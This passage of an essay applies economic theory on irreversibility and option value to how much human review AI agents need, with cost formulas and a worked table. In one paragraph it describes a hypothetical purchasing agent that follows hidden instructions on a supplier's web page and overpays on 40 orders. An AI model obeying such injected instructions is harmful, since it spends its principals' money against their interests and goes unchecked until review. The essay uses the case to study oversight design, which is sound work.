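It seems natural that anyone who expects better information should keep more choices open. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) proved that when a decision-maker can either commit permanently or leave the choice open, the prospect of more information never makes committing more attractive. He proved that the intuition also holds for a planner who decides how much farmland to pave for roads and can't turn the roads back into farms.

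It fails in other cases. Epstein considers a person who spreads their spending over three periods. Money spent in the first period cannot be recovered. The return on savings in the second period is uncertain, but the person will learn something about it before deciding how much to save then. Expecting to learn more gives them a reason to keep more money available, but it also means they will manage the remaining money better, so they can afford to spend more now.

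Which reason is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how fast an extra dollar loses value as someone gets richer. When it equals 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much if spending doubles, and the two reasons cancel. Below 1, the prospect of learning increases saving, and above 1 it reduces saving. The earlier illustration of the dismal theorem assumes relative risk aversion of 2, since an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable whenever consumption halves. A saver with those preferences would save less if they expected better information.

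The effect can be small. Suppose first-period savings earn nothing, second-period savings are equally likely to halve or double, and the person cares equally about all three periods. By Epstein's formula, someone with a risk aversion of 2 saves 67.9% of their wealth in the first period if they expect to learn nothing, and 67.6% if they expect to learn the return before choosing how much to save in the second. With a risk aversion of 0.5, expecting to learn the return raises the share from 68.0% to 68.6%.

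Epstein finds a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machines before it learns more about the price of its product, but hires workers afterwards. Expecting that information makes the firm order fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more if they can't. The benefits office is in much the same position if it has to buy checking software now and can hire reviewers after an audit.

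*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* defends the cautious conclusion and finds that it holds more widely than economists generally recognise. But it also finds that the conclusion fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which in Epstein's savings model means a risk aversion well above 1. Approving a single AI action is an all-or-nothing choice, and the case for caution stands. But knowing that a better tool is coming doesn't show whether to keep more or less of an oversight fund for next year.

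### Costs that nobody gets back

Precautions can be irreversible too. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), which the OECD quotes, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue that a firm gives up the option of waiting when it makes an investment it can't recover. The value of that option is part of the investment's cost.

Suppose the supplier of the benefits office's checker offers the $200,000 yearly price only on a five-year contract, and charges $260,000 for one year at a time. The office thinks there is a 40% chance that, after the first year, its AI developer will start including an equally good checker for free. The five-year contract costs $1 million whatever happens. Buying year by year costs an average of $884,000, because the office can stop paying if the free checker arrives. Buying year by year is therefore the better choice, even though the yearly price is 30% higher.

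Delay can also cause permanent losses. Sunstein's example is an oil project in Alaska that starts five years late, which leaves people without its oil during those years. An applicant who goes without money for food for a week while waiting for a reviewer suffers a more serious permanent loss. The OECD makes the same point about climate change, where both the money spent on cutting emissions and the damage from waiting may be irreversible. An organisation that puts a premium on irreversible harm from its AI system, but not on irreversible harm from its checks, will spend too much on checks.

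### Errors that spread until someone finds them

An error that is cheap to undo on the day it happens can be very expensive to undo a month later. Suppose undoing an AI agent's wrong action costs $200 at first and $50 more for each day that nobody notices. After six days it costs $500, and checking the action beforehand would have been just as good. Reviewing actions afterward therefore makes sense only if it finds errors within about six days.

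Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. One supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and pays 20% above the market price 40 times before the monthly review. If every order were at the limit, it would overpay by about 8,300 rupees each time, or 333,000 in total. If it placed two such orders each working day, a daily review would have limited the loss to about 17,000.

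They propose a formula for how much review such an agent needs:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

T is the expected cost per action, a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of a review and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The spread factor, β, sets how much that harm grows as more of the other actions also go unreviewed. If β is zero, errors don't spread, and the cheapest policy is to review everything when h is above c and nothing when it is below. If errors do spread, the best unreviewed share is

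a = (c − h) ÷ (2βh)

whenever that lies between 0 and 1. The expected harm from leaving one more action unreviewed is h × (1 + 2βa), because that action can do harm itself and also worsen the harm from the others. The organisation should stop adding unreviewed actions when this reaches the cost of a review.

The table applies the formula with a $10 review and the spread factor of 1.5 that Darapaneni and colleagues use.

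| Harm per unreviewed action | Best unreviewed share | Cost per action at that share | Cost with no review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $2.50 | 100% | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| $3.00 | 78% | $7.28 | $7.50 |
| $3.33 | 67% | $7.78 | $8.33 |
| $8.00 | 8% | $9.92 | $20.00 |
| $10.00 | 0% | $10.00 | $25.00 |

Darapaneni and colleagues report a best unreviewed share of 0.78 for an agent whose harm per action is a third of the review cost. Their formula gives 0.67 for that harm. It gives 0.78 only if the harm is 0.3 of the review cost, so they probably rounded 0.3 to a third in the text. Their other result, 0.08 for a harm of 0.8, is correct.

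The slip noticeably changes staffing, since an organisation would review 22% of actions instead of 33%, but it barely changes cost. With a harm of $3.33, leaving 78% of actions unreviewed costs $7.84 per action, only 6 cents more than the best share. An organisation needs to know roughly how harmful its errors are, even if it doesn't find the exact optimum, because reviewing nothing costs almost the minimum when the harm is $3 and twice the minimum when it is $8.

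Nobody has measured the harm or the spread factor for a real agent, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also leaves out an important benefit of review: finding one error can stop the rest. If a reviewer looked at a random 22% of the purchasing agent's orders as it placed them, and recognised the fault on sight, the overpayments would end after an average of 4 or 5 orders instead of 40. Even a 5% sample would end them after about 17. A small sample does much better against one error that repeats than against 40 unrelated errors, because finding one unrelated error does nothing about the other 39.

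Errors also spread when several AI agents pass work to one another. Darapaneni and colleagues assume that each agent in a chain has a 3% chance of losing part of what the user wanted. The chance of at least one such loss is 14.1% after five agents and 26.3% after ten. Suppose the first nine agents only gather information and write drafts, and the tenth sends a payment. A reviewer who compares the final draft with the user's original request just before the payment can catch an error from any of the first nine. Reviewing every step would cost ten times as much, and most of those reviews would check work that the organisation could redo.

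Under their template for a company's rules, the governing council lists the types of irreversible action that always need human review. A fixed list is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on estimates of h or β. The list should include only permanent actions that could do serious harm, because otherwise reviewers would spend much of their time approving trivial ones, such as deleting duplicate files.
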